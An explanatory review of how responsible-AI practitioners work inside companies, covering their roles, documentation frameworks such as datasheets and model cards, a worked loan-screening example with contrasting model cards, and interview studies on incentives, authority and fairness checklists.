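# Responsible-AI practitioners in companies: organisational barriers, documentation and the search for causes of unfairness

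## Responsible-AI work in companies and the documents it uses

Responsible AI (RAI) is work inside an organisation to make AI systems fair, safe, transparent and accountable. It includes testing whether a product fails more often for some groups of people than for others, recording where training data came from, and ruling out harmful uses. An RAI practitioner is anyone in a company who does this work, full-time or alongside another job. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), most technology companies took up RAI in earnest around 2018.

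### Who does the work

Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022. Because what recruiters hope for may differ from the actual work, the pair also interviewed 14 people who held such posts. They identified seven occupations. Technical researchers develop methods the company needs, while researchers from policy, design or social science study company policy and assess impacts. Engineers build tools that monitor for bias, and data scientists test models for fairness. Managers bring responsible AI into product development, directors set the strategy for the whole company, and policy analysts work out what laws and policies require.

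People without official responsible-AI (RAI) roles do a good part of the work. Of the 26 practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 11 volunteered time outside their official duties. The other 15 had official RAI roles, and seven of them had moved from another job in the same organisation: four from project management, two from research and one from law.

Many more people encounter responsible AI (RAI) without seeking it out, such as a designer who has to answer a fairness question before a release or a product manager who finds a new form in the launch procedure. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) calls such people non-champions. A champion is someone motivated or appointed to advance RAI, and Microsoft uses the word as a role title.

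A company may appoint a chief responsible AI officer or add responsibility for responsible AI to an existing post, such as chief technology officer. Both are options in the questionnaire for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024). Smaller firms often have neither arrangement. Rismani and Moon note that usually only large technology companies can afford specialists, while the rest rely on free guidance or hire outside consultants and auditors.

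### One product from problem definition to launch

A hypothetical lender wants software to screen applications for small personal loans. A model will estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and the software will reject anyone below a cut-off.

The product manager starts by writing down the problem: decisions take too long and too many loans go bad. An RAI task can arise even at this step, because somebody can ask who suffers from a wrong answer and whether software should reject people at all. Suppose a lawyer and a designer raise these questions, and the team agrees that staff will review every proposed rejection. The change takes almost no work at this stage, but it would take a lot after the engineers had built a fully automatic system.

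Next, data scientists collect records of past loans. The RAI task is to find out and document whom the records cover. The records can't show whether applicants the lender refused would have repaid, a gap that is easy to overlook. The data scientists then train the model, choose the cut-off and compare errors across groups of applicants. Meanwhile, designers decide what rejected applicants see and how they can appeal, and engineers connect the model to the rest of the software.

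This lender reviews a system before launch. The head of consumer lending approves the release, the legal department can block it, and the RAI specialist can recommend a delay but cannot impose one. Other companies divide this authority differently. The questionnaire for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* allows for companies with no risk-management framework as well as those with checkpoints throughout an AI system's life and a person responsible for each. Someone has to keep measuring the system after launch because the applicants change and engineers retrain the models.

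RAI tasks can enter a project late. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a Google research team that began documenting a dataset only after completing it. The dataset contained 30,000 images labelled with the perceived age and gender of the people in them. Internal reviewers checked it against the company's AI principles and recommended that the team document it. The resulting document showed that nearly 40% of the age labels read "unknown". The reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable and had to ask the team how the labelling had worked.

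### Disparities and fairness metrics

A disparity is a difference between groups of people in how often a system errs or gives a favourable result. A fairness metric is a number that measures one kind of disparity.

Suppose the lender tests its model on 12,000 old loans whose outcomes it knows. The model would have approved 85% of borrowers aged 30 or over and 71% of younger ones, a disparity of 14 percentage points. The data scientists can also look only at borrowers who repaid. The model would have rejected 9% of the older group and 21% of the younger, so a reliable borrower under 30 is more than twice as likely to be wrongly rejected.

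These two metrics can lead to different verdicts on the same model. Under the 80% rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice, each group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. The younger borrowers' approval rate is about 83% of the older borrowers', so the lender passes despite the gap in wrongful rejections. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) point out that some definitions of fairness provably conflict. Even in lending, where US law requires fair decisions, they see no fixed threshold for fairness that applies regardless of context.

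Which error counts as worse also depends on who bears it. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) give the example of surveillance, where operators worry about what the system misses and the people being watched worry about false alarms. In lending, the lender loses money on a bad loan, while the applicant bears the harm of a wrongful refusal.

A fairness toolkit is software that computes fairness metrics and offers methods for reducing disparities. These metrics do not identify the root cause of a disparity, meaning the step in making or using the system that, if changed, would remove it.

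### The documentation frameworks

A documentation framework is a standard set of questions or headings for describing a model, dataset or AI system. Six of the best known appeared between 2018 and 2022, and five of them had authors at large technology companies. They respond to the same complaint, that developers were building on datasets and models they knew very little about.

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) of the University of Washington proposed data statements, which describe collections of speech and writing. A data statement records why the curators chose the texts, which variety of a language they contain, who the speakers were and who labelled the material. It also covers the situation in which people spoke or wrote, the type of text, the recording quality and any older datasets included in the new one. Bender and Friedman recommended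 putting the full version in system documentation or the paper that introduces a dataset, and a summary of 60 to 100 words in every later paper that uses it. Developers and users of language technology should be able to judge from the statement where a system will fail. Bender and Friedman hoped data statements would reduce bias, make scientific claims more careful and help companies avoid public embarrassment.

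Datasheets have a wider scope. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. They posted a first draft in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021. A datasheet's seven headings follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues advised creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. For the same reason, they did not want software to fill in the answers.

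They also tested the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when they were grouped under one heading, so the final version spreads them across the stages of the work. On the advice of outside lawyers, they replaced the questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones that require no legal judgement.

Google's data cards are shorter and more visual than datasheets. Pushkarna and colleagues spent two years on them and made 22 cards with 12 teams. Their template covers 31 themes, from funding and access to labelling and fairness tests. Each theme has questions at three levels of detail. For example, a team first states whether a dataset contains sensitive attributes such as race, then whether it collected them on purpose, and then why it did so and what this means for users. Teams found the third level hardest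 because nobody had written down the reasons. Data cards are intended for people who review a dataset or make decisions about it and can get technical help. Pushkarna and colleagues think that members of the public who use the finished product need a different kind of explanation. Dataset cards, which are shorter still, are the documentation pages for datasets on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models and datasets.

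Model cards, also from Google, document the trained model rather than the data. A card is one or two pages long and has nine headings, which the sample below follows. The main part is a table or chart of errors for each group separately and for combinations such as older women, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. They intended cards for many kinds of reader, including developers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use a card to seek redress.

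Most products combine several models with ordinary software and human decisions, and two frameworks document the whole product. One is FactSheets, which Arnold and colleagues at IBM modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer vouches for its own tests. The headings are purpose, basic performance, safety (which includes fairness), security and lineage (a record of which data and model versions went into a service). FactSheets are meant for customers with less expertise than the supplier. They would be voluntary at first, but Arnold and colleagues expected them to spread through competition as customers came to prefer suppliers that published them.

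Meta's system cards explain a whole product to both experts and laypeople. The design that Procope, Cheema and colleagues present in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* includes a diagram of the components, links to each model's model card, and a worked example that follows one input through the system. Meta tried it on the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta acknowledges that a card becomes outdated as the system changes and that too much detail could help attackers. Meta (2023) later published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy*, use the same name for a scorecard from an audit, and OpenAI and Anthropic use it for the long safety reports they publish with new models.

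All these proposals are meant to make the maker think while writing the document and to help readers choose well. Both aims depend on honest and careful writers, as Mitchell and colleagues admit about their own cards. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), who designed the Hugging Face dataset card, warn in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* that a team may write down a known harm to justify the work and then leave the harm in place.

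The documentation frameworks also have gaps. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding a security section to model cards and datasheets. Still, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, describe model cards as the main documentation framework for AI models, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes barring any training dataset without a datasheet from a company's registry.

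### A model card filled in badly and well

The two model cards below are invented examples for the lender's model, under the nine headings of Mitchell and colleagues. The bad card copies two real practices. Pushkarna and colleagues saw Google teams write "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, and the Hugging Face dataset template puts "More Information Needed" in empty sections by default.

| Heading | Filled in badly | Filled in well |
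|---|---|---|
| Model details | Machine-learning model for credit. | LoanScreen 2.1, March 2026, by the consumer-credit team. Combines many small decision trees. Unlike version 2.0, does not use postcodes. Questions to the team's shared mailbox. |
| Intended use | Loan decisions. | Sorts applications for personal loans up to €15,000; staff review every proposed rejection. Not for mortgages, business loans or setting interest rates. |
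| Factors | N/A | Errors may vary with age, sex and time in the country. Results cover age and sex; the lender does not record time in the country. |
| Metrics | Accuracy. | Wrongful rejections: share of repaying borrowers the model would reject. Missed defaults: share of defaulting borrowers it would approve. Cut-off chosen to hold missed defaults near one in three. |
| Evaluation data | Internal test set. | 12,000 loans from 2023, none of them in the training data; 2,400 went to borrowers under 30. |
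| Training data | Proprietary. | 90,000 loans from 2018 to 2022; 11% went to borrowers under 30. |
| Quantitative analyses | 86% accurate. | 86% accurate overall. Wrongful rejections: 21% under 30 (margin of error 1.8 points), 9% at 30 or over (0.6). Women under 30: 26% (2.9). Men under 30: 17% (2.2). Missed defaults: 30% under 30 (4.5), 35% at 30 or over (3.0). |
| Ethical considerations | We take fairness seriously. The model does not use gender. | A wrongful rejection may push someone to a costlier lender. Staff review is the only safeguard so far, and nobody has measured whether it narrows the age gap. |
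| Caveats and recommendations | More Information Needed | All test loans went to people the lender had accepted, so error rates for other applicants are unknown. Measure the effect of staff review before launch; repeat all tests after six months. |

Both cards describe the same model and give the correct figure of 86%, but only the card on the right gives the head of consumer lending a reason to hold the launch. The left card's remark about gender is true but misleadingly reassuring, because a model that never receives an applicant's gender can still make more mistakes about women. The left card also has text under every heading, so anyone who only counted empty sections would rate it complete. This matters when measuring uptake, meaning how many teams use a framework and how fully they complete it.

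### Kinds of evidence

Research on RAI work uses several methods, each suited to a different question. Interviews and workshops can reveal how a barrier operates and how practitioners explain it, but two dozen volunteers cannot show how common it is. Surveys can estimate that, to the extent that respondents are representative and answer candidly. Researchers who watch a team at work see things that people forget or prefer not to mention, but they usually study only one or two companies. Counts of published documents measure uptake, but they miss cards that companies keep internal and cannot show whether anybody read the public ones. Testing whether a document or tool changes what people notice or do requires an experiment, and results from a short exercise may not carry over to a team with a deadline. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys,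 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments.

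## Interviews on competing priorities, authority and incentives

Few people in technology companies argue openly against RAI. Ali, Christin and colleagues report in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) that ethics workers found most product teams agreeable and willing to help. Wang, Datta and Dickerson conclude in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) that companies rarely oppose RAI but often neglect it when other interests compete. Most of what researchers know about how this happens comes from interviews with practitioners whose RAI work was neglected.

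### Who took part

Four interview studies supply most of the evidence. Rakova, Yang and colleagues conducted 26 interviews at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. In 2023, Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 people from 13 companies. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people from eight US companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics*.

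These interviews can show how RAI work loses out to other priorities, but not how often this happens. They also cannot show whether giving an RAI team more authority would make products fairer, because none of these researchers measured the products' fairness.

The participants were also volunteers, most of whom already cared about the subject. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This means the people under the tightest restrictions are missing, and it is hard to guess whether their accounts would be more or less favourable. All four teams asked interviewees to suggest other participants. Because the field is so small, some people may have spoken to more than one team, which makes the agreement among the studies weaker evidence than it appears.

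For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) instead used an agency to recruit 23 practitioners at 10 organisations, with quotas for gender, role, sector and company size. They too found that company structures made RAI work harder, whether instructions came from the top or the initiative came from below. But they also selected people who were already applying RAI values in their jobs.

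The interviews mostly leave out the product side. One director, whom Ali and colleagues call Siva (a pseudonym), had never needed to consult the fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

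### How RAI work loses to a launch

Product teams work towards targets for figures such as revenue, monthly users or clicks, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that they usually plan in periods of two weeks to three months. Promotions depend on those figures, so an engineer who spends a month checking error rates for older users may have no gains to report at the next review. Volunteers told Rakova and colleagues that they didn't know how to fit responsible-AI work into their performance evaluations.

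The benefits of RAI are hard to express in the same figures. James, a PhD student in the study by Ali and colleagues, interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. He was studying whether the company should make its products more responsible by adding friction, meaning small obstacles that slow users down. To persuade anyone, he had to show that the company would lose more money without the friction than with it. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there.

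Since the targets leave RAI out, managers seldom set aside time or staff for it. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked alone on RAI. A practitioner who wants to relabel a faulty dataset may have to ask the product team to pay for it out of the project budget. *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem from 11 interviews and a workshop in Switzerland. Money was the most frequent difficulty. Companies often had no RAI budget or underestimated the cost, and some projects would earn less if they met RAI requirements. One interviewee said that a manager who badly wanted a project to succeed might look for ways around the checks.

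RAI practitioners also tend to arrive late, often after the engineers have trained the model. Starting earlier is hard to arrange. Someone at a large financial company told Wang and colleagues that thousands of teams there were building models at any given time and that about 80% of the models never went into use. Specialists could not join every project from the beginning. Ahlawat and colleagues heard of product teams that kept their release dates secret, which also made planning harder.

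An RAI practitioner may not have findings until after the product manager has a launch date, and the product manager decides. An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before release was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company already had RAI guidelines and a release procedure. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, RAI teams had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem seldom interferes with a product goal, but fixing it can take time or remove a feature.

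Fixes can interfere with products, as two of their cases show. In one, RAI staff wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team saw the ability to handle them as a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. In the other, a company hurriedly added a list of blocked terms before publicly demonstrating new products, and the list broke other systems. Interviewees said product teams often preferred such patches because they avoided delays, even though they left the cause of the problem in place.

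Several practitioners accepted this division of power because they saw themselves as providers of information who lacked the background to make the final decision. The applied scientist quoted above was frustrated when teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, since they also had to consider cost and usefulness.

Public criticism can quickly give practitioners more influence over product teams. Practitioners told Ahlawat and colleagues that during a scandal, an election or a period of unrest they could impose changes that product teams would normally resist. Companies already knew about some of the problems that dominated the news after the release of generative AI products, but had not made fixing them a priority. In several of the organisations Rakova and colleagues studied, managers created a full-time RAI team only after volunteers had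 investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

### Prevalent, emerging and hoped-for practices

Rakova and colleagues sorted the practices into three groups: prevalent practices, which interviewees described most often; emerging practices, which existed but were less common; and hoped-for practices, which interviewees described when asked directly about the ideal future. The table summarises the results under four questions that they believe every company has to answer.

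| Question | Prevalent in late 2019 | Emerging | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company act? | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Before anyone complains, through reviews and staff training | Before risks arise, with tools and procedures for assessing every model |
| How does it measure success? | By revenue, clicks and user numbers | With company-wide measures of RAI risk | By effects on society as well, in both product targets and staff evaluations |
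| Who is responsible? | Nobody clearly; much depends on one person's seniority and interest | Several teams, sometimes with an internal review board | Everyone involved in a product, with a required RAI review before release |
| How does it settle conflicts? | Individuals follow their own values and use personal contacts | Rigid incentives discourage staff from dealing with conflicts they have identified | Leaders set RAI priorities and turn them into goals for each employee |

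The emerging answer to the last question is not an improvement. Some companies had replaced individual judgement with fixed procedures, but those procedures rewarded other things, such as technically complex solutions. Rakova and colleagues warn that a company can move away from its employees' hopes this way while appearing to become more organised. The arrangements in the hoped-for column are only wishes, and nobody had tested whether they would work.

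The researchers then presented early findings at a workshop during a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed a fictional company that followed the prevalent practices. Several groups wanted a veto. They argued that a company should ask whether to build a system at all before asking how to make it fair, and that work must stop if the answer is no. Oversight committees, investors, board members and employees with whistleblower protection should all be able to use the veto, and no other consideration should override it. The groups also saw that such measures depend on one another. For instance, an open staff meeting about company values achieves little if people are afraid to speak.

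Some of the emerging practices have since become more common. Deng and colleagues report more specialised RAI jobs and more routine fairness tests in studies from 2023 onwards, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Authority seems to have changed less. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations with public commitments to RAI and established governance frameworks. Under competitive pressure to release products quickly, the people responsible for ethics still lacked authority to change important strategic decisions. Four cases cannot isolate the effect of competition, but the pattern matches what practitioners described years earlier.

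### Persuasion and personal risk

"Decoupling" is sociologists' term for a gap between an organisation's official policy and its daily practice or results. Ali and colleagues found such a gap in AI ethics and argue that individual employees were left to close it. They call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because the employees have to win support for new practices without the authority to require them.

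Much of the job is diplomacy. Dave, an ethics worker, would find out which member of a product team had the most influence and make sure that person was there when he presented results. Ayesha, a PhD student who had worked at several companies, needed engineers' help but could not message them too often without damaging the relationship. Kate, another PhD student, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help make a better product.

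Ethics workers spent more time with interested teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent or annoyed ones. A product could therefore get a careful review because its manager was curious, while a riskier one got none. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the work depended on. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier staff had tried.

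Relying on individuals also puts them at risk. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, and he left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to report it. He saw no protection for himself if he did. People from marginalised groups may face more of this pressure. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that those most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves and felt obliged to speak up. She had to answer hostile remarks tactfully because she could not simply shut them down.

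Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed also described stress, and several had left their organisations within a year. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study pointed out that an engineer with a bad manager can usually move to another team, whereas a company often has only one RAI team.

A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a more formal system. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to review and approve any product classed as a sensitive use in the assessment. Interviewees mostly liked this arrangement because the review no longer depended on someone's goodwill.

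### Why companies do give RAI priority

Wang and colleagues asked what had led companies to put more resources into responsible AI. They grouped the answers under six headings: outside attention, regulation, the company's finances and legal form, business success, culture and individuals, and how easy the work is to do. Most of these factors could also work against responsible AI.

All 16 interviewees mentioned fear of bad press. Several kept examples of how other companies had failed, which they used in meetings, and a few took these from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. One company kept its RAI work quiet because any public claim might invite criticism. Customers' trust mattered too, especially in finance and healthcare, where losing it is damaging.

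Companies' main regulatory concern was fines, but they also feared that even a lawsuit with little chance of success could force them to hand over embarrassing documents. Some companies did more than the law required, either to prepare for stricter rules or to convince regulators that voluntary action was enough. But legal limits on collecting sensitive data can prevent a team from measuring disparities at all. One practitioner got around this by recording people's pronouns instead of their gender.

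Money and legal form affected how much freedom a company had to pursue RAI. Interviewees found non-profit organisations more receptive to RAI, and outside grants sometimes paid for longer projects. RAI budgets rose and fell with the economy. Some companies saw a business opportunity when competitors cut their RAI teams, and presented themselves as the responsible alternative.

Chance also played a part. One chief executive was inspired by attending FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. An executive whose earlier responsible-AI project had not produced worthwhile results might resist the next one.

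Finally, teams were more willing to do RAI work when it was easy. One practitioner made an RAI change while the company was moving to new hardware anyway. Another negotiated "time-boxes", in which a team delayed its launch by a fixed number of weeks and had to show that it was using them to work on RAI problems. Teams accepted the delay because they knew when it would end. But a time-box only requires a team to work on the problems, so users are still harmed if that work fails.

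Wang and colleagues deliberately collected successes, so their list does not show how often the same arguments failed. Two of the three authors also worked for a company in the RAI business. The authors do not endorse every tactic, and they concede that methods that have worked within the profit system may ease the underlying problems more than solve them.

### The argument from profit

Many practitioners make their case in commercial terms. They tell managers that fixing a problem before launch is cheaper than fixing it afterwards, that fairer products attract more customers, or that a lawsuit would cost more than a delay. Ahlawat and colleagues found that practitioners did this by presenting ethics as a legal requirement, as part of product quality, or as a response to a crisis. Legal arguments were the most effective. In one interviewee's experience, a single lawyer who says that regulation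 requires a change can overcome any amount of resistance from executives.

Influence gained this way can last. At one company, RAI staff started a voluntary release review and had to chase teams to take part. Later, with senior leaders' support, the review became compulsory. Other practitioners agreed shared targets with product teams or added fairness metrics to the software for comparing two versions of a product. Engineers then saw fairness results next to business results, although they did not always act on the fairness results.

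The lender in the earlier example could justify correcting its model on grounds of profit. The model would wrongly reject 21% of reliable borrowers under 30, all of whom would have paid interest. But suppose the model also made many mistakes about a group that sent in only 40 applications a year, and correcting them would delay the launch by a month. On commercial grounds, the lender should then leave those mistakes uncorrected.

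Ahlawat and colleagues heard of real cases like the second. An engineer wanted to improve local community content on a social media platform, but the product team resisted because there was too little of this content to change the team's main metrics. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work done if it clearly hurt product results and addressed no near-term legal risk. The title *Minimum Viable Ethics* refers to this narrowing of ethics work and plays on "minimum viable product", the software industry's name for the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

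Critics go further and say that appealing to profit encourages companies to do only what is visible. Deng and colleagues cite work by Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024) on organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without dealing with the underlying harms. Practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also worried that commercial reasons were more likely to produce surface compliance than real change.

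Defenders have two replies. Zimmer and colleagues (2022), whom Deng and colleagues also cite, hold that a company cannot separate its commercial interests from those of society and should make the long-term financial value of RAI central to its strategy. A more modest reply, made by one practitioner in Wang and colleagues' study, is that someone who wins small changes through compromise may achieve more than someone whom product teams ignore. Two other practitioners said that even commitments made for show can lead to real action.

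Much of this dispute depends on what companies would do if practitioners stopped talking about profit. If they would do nothing, a narrow programme is still a gain. The critics have a stronger case where commercial or legal work displaces other work, and Ahlawat and colleagues found some evidence of that. One team had worked on transparency and on explaining automated decisions until it was moved to legal compliance. A member complained that the team now served the company rather than the people who would use its products. But nobody has compared the results of commercial and moral arguments across similar companies.

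Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies count how often they approve a product update that exceeds the limit on a bias metric. If that happened regularly, the metric would have little influence on approvals.

### Startups and large firms

Startups generally find it harder to get support for RAI, according to Deng and colleagues. People at small companies often understand why they should test for bias, but the company may run out of money before the tests bring any benefit. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) describes organisations with few resources, a greater risk of failure and no research team to consult. It also points out that most earlier research drew on large technology companies and universities, where researchers could find participants more easily. As a result, there is less evidence on startups.

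A startup also has less freedom to set its own priorities. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed founders and staff of young US companies, which depend heavily on other organisations to survive. The interviewees repeatedly mentioned pressure from investors and regulators. One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues said that a startup has more room for social aims when it is not trying to raise money.

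Small companies have some advantages, though. If their leaders agree on a mission, they can act on it without persuading several layers of management. RAI can also be essential to their business. An employee of a small company in the hiring industry said that many of its potential customers were small firms that could not risk using biased software, so the company would have no customers unless they trusted it. Another interviewee thought that competing on responsibility was easier for a company than matching better-funded rivals in generative AI.

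Large companies can afford specialists, training and shared software for fairness tests, but most of the accounts of fixed launch dates, constant reorganisations and powerless RAI teams come from them. Of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, 18 worked for companies with at least 80,000 employees, and the smallest company in the study by Ali and colleagues had about 6,000. More money would let many startups do work they now skip, but an RAI team at a large company may already have the money and the test results and still need a product manager's consent to change anything.

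## Interviews and workshops on guidance, training and checklists

Some practitioners have a willing manager and enough time but still do not know what to do, and published principles give them little help. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, most of which shared the same few values, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. People can agree on those words but disagree about what they require in practice, and they may not notice until they have to make a decision.

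### What "be fair" leaves open

If the lender with the loan-screening model adopts the principle that its models must be fair, the team still has at least five decisions to make.

| Decision | What the lender has to settle |
|---|---|
| Which groups? | If the lender compares only age groups, it will miss that the model wrongly rejects women under 30 more often than men of the same age. |
| Which harm? | A wrongful refusal is one harm. An appeals page that blind applicants cannot use is another, and no test of the model will reveal it. |
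| Which measure? | The model passes on approval rates but does much worse for younger borrowers on wrongful rejections. |
| What level is acceptable? | The gap in wrongful rejections is 12 percentage points. The lender could insist on zero, allow five, or allow any gap that staff review later corrects. |
| Who signs off? | The head of consumer lending approves the release. Nobody has yet said who decides what to do if the gap widens a year later. |

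Two teams could settle these points in opposite ways and both report that they followed the principle. A company policy that requires a fairness review has the same problem unless it also states what result would fail. The practitioners in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) wanted their organisations to help with this by providing guidance and resources for designing tests that compare results across groups.

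### A checklist written with practitioners

A checklist can break a principle into steps, but checklists have a mixed record in other fields. Airline pilots skipped items that seemed redundant and missed critical actions, and surgeons at first refused to use theirs. Madaio and colleagues thought this happened partly because the designers had not involved the users, so they wrote an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies.

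The researchers began with 14 interviews about how people handled fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at their institution drafted a checklist covering six stages, from the first idea for a system to its operation after launch. The team then held 27 90-minute workshops. In the first eight, 19 participants stuck notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items their teams would find easy or hard. The researchers revised the draft and took it to 21 people in the other 19 workshops, where they also showed storyboards, comic strips in which a company used the checklist well or badly.

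Participants said fairness work depended on someone happening to notice a problem and talking about it with whoever sat nearby. The release procedure had no step for raising such concerns, so anyone who did risked a reputation for holding up products. Participants hoped a checklist would make speaking up routine. One wanted an equivalent of the "big red button" in software security, which anybody could press without being labelled a troublemaker.

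They also wanted the items to come up at existing pauses in their work, such as design reviews, and asked for worked examples and the freedom to adapt the list. Items about consulting the people a system would affect and about monitoring fairness after launch looked especially hard. Teams lacked the resources and methods for the consultation, and after launch they monitored revenue, speed and user numbers but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand.

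Most participants liked the idea of a checklist, but several feared box-ticking. One remembered colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed that their software was secure. Others expected teams to game any numerical target, since product managers have an incentive to look as if they have done the right thing. Some participants still wanted fairness to count in performance measures. One product manager suggested showing a vice-president a red, yellow or green rating for every product manager each quarter, although product managers could easily game such a rating.

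Madaio and colleagues left numerical thresholds out of their finished *AI Fairness Checklist*. Each team defines its own fairness criteria and decides how far results may deviate from them. If results deviate further, the team revises the system, or records why it cannot and considers stopping. The researchers warn in the preamble that completing the items will not guarantee fairness.

This makes the list harder to game, but it leaves most of the five decisions to the team. The lender would learn that it has to choose groups, harms, a measure and a limit, but not which ones. It would also learn that it needs a process for deciding when to shut the system down, but not who should make the final decision. A company could fill in these answers for its own products, but that would create the kind of target that participants distrusted.

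Co-design workshops, in which future users help to design a tool, are good at finding items that people misunderstand, steps that don't fit their work, and objections the designers had not thought of. They cannot show that the tool works, because participants in the workshops run by Madaio and colleagues commented on a checklist they had not used, in a room with the people who had made it, and with no launch date to meet. Like the people in the interview studies, they were volunteers. Madaio and colleagues planned to try the checklist with product teams afterwards.

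### Adapting the checklist to a team's own work

The published checklist came with an invitation to customise it but no instructions for doing so. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to customise it. In interviews of about an hour, each practitioner described a recent project, adapted the checklist to it while thinking aloud, and drew a storyboard of how the team would carry out the adaptation.

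Adapting the items took a lot of work. Someone in healthcare had to add rules about patient data, and a policy adviser wanted to group the items by theme instead of by stage. Each item also had to become a task with a deadline and a named person responsible for it. The adviser loved the item about who gains and who loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?"

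The same adviser wanted to attach the checklist to the existing privacy review because staff were tired of reviews. Madaio and colleagues point out that fairness could then be overlooked among privacy concerns. They saw a similar difficulty with project-management software, which suits one-off tasks, but fairness tests need repeating whenever the model or its users change.

Participants mostly expected product managers to adapt the checklist, though one complained that nobody was clearly responsible for doing so. They were even less sure who should judge whether a team had completed an item properly, or who could stop a product after a bad result. One product manager wanted a trained RAI adviser to review the finished checklist, but most participants knew of nobody in their organisation with enough expertise.

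Adapting the checklist had the benefit of making teams talk about fairness early. One data science manager used the first project meeting to discuss whether a model should include race or gender. If someone questioned those variables months later, the team could point to that conversation and explain that it needed them to measure differences between groups. But the manager said this relied on good faith, and did not know how to get a whole company to act that way.

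In their review, Deng and colleagues treat this study as evidence that practitioners now build fairness checklists into their daily work, which they rarely did in 2020. The evidence is weak, because only four of the 13 participants had ever used a checklist for AI fairness or ethics, and the other nine were describing what they would do.

### Learning on the job

A team can adapt a checklist only if someone on it understands responsible AI (RAI). More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that practitioners lack expertise or training, even when RAI is their assigned task. Some misuse fairness toolkits as a result. Others know their own field but cannot explain it to the rest of the team. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners went beyond their job descriptions to make up for such gaps in knowledge and communication, for example by explaining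 abstract fairness concepts to colleagues in other roles.

For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners about how they learn responsible AI (RAI), and 24 educators who had developed RAI training or learning materials for practitioners. Most participants had taught themselves from company repositories, online courses, research papers and social media. They worried about the quality of what they found, and they needed to know the right search terms to find it. A newcomer might search for "fairness" at a company that now uses the term "responsible AI". People also learned from colleagues, and some became the person others went to with questions when they had only just started learning themselves.

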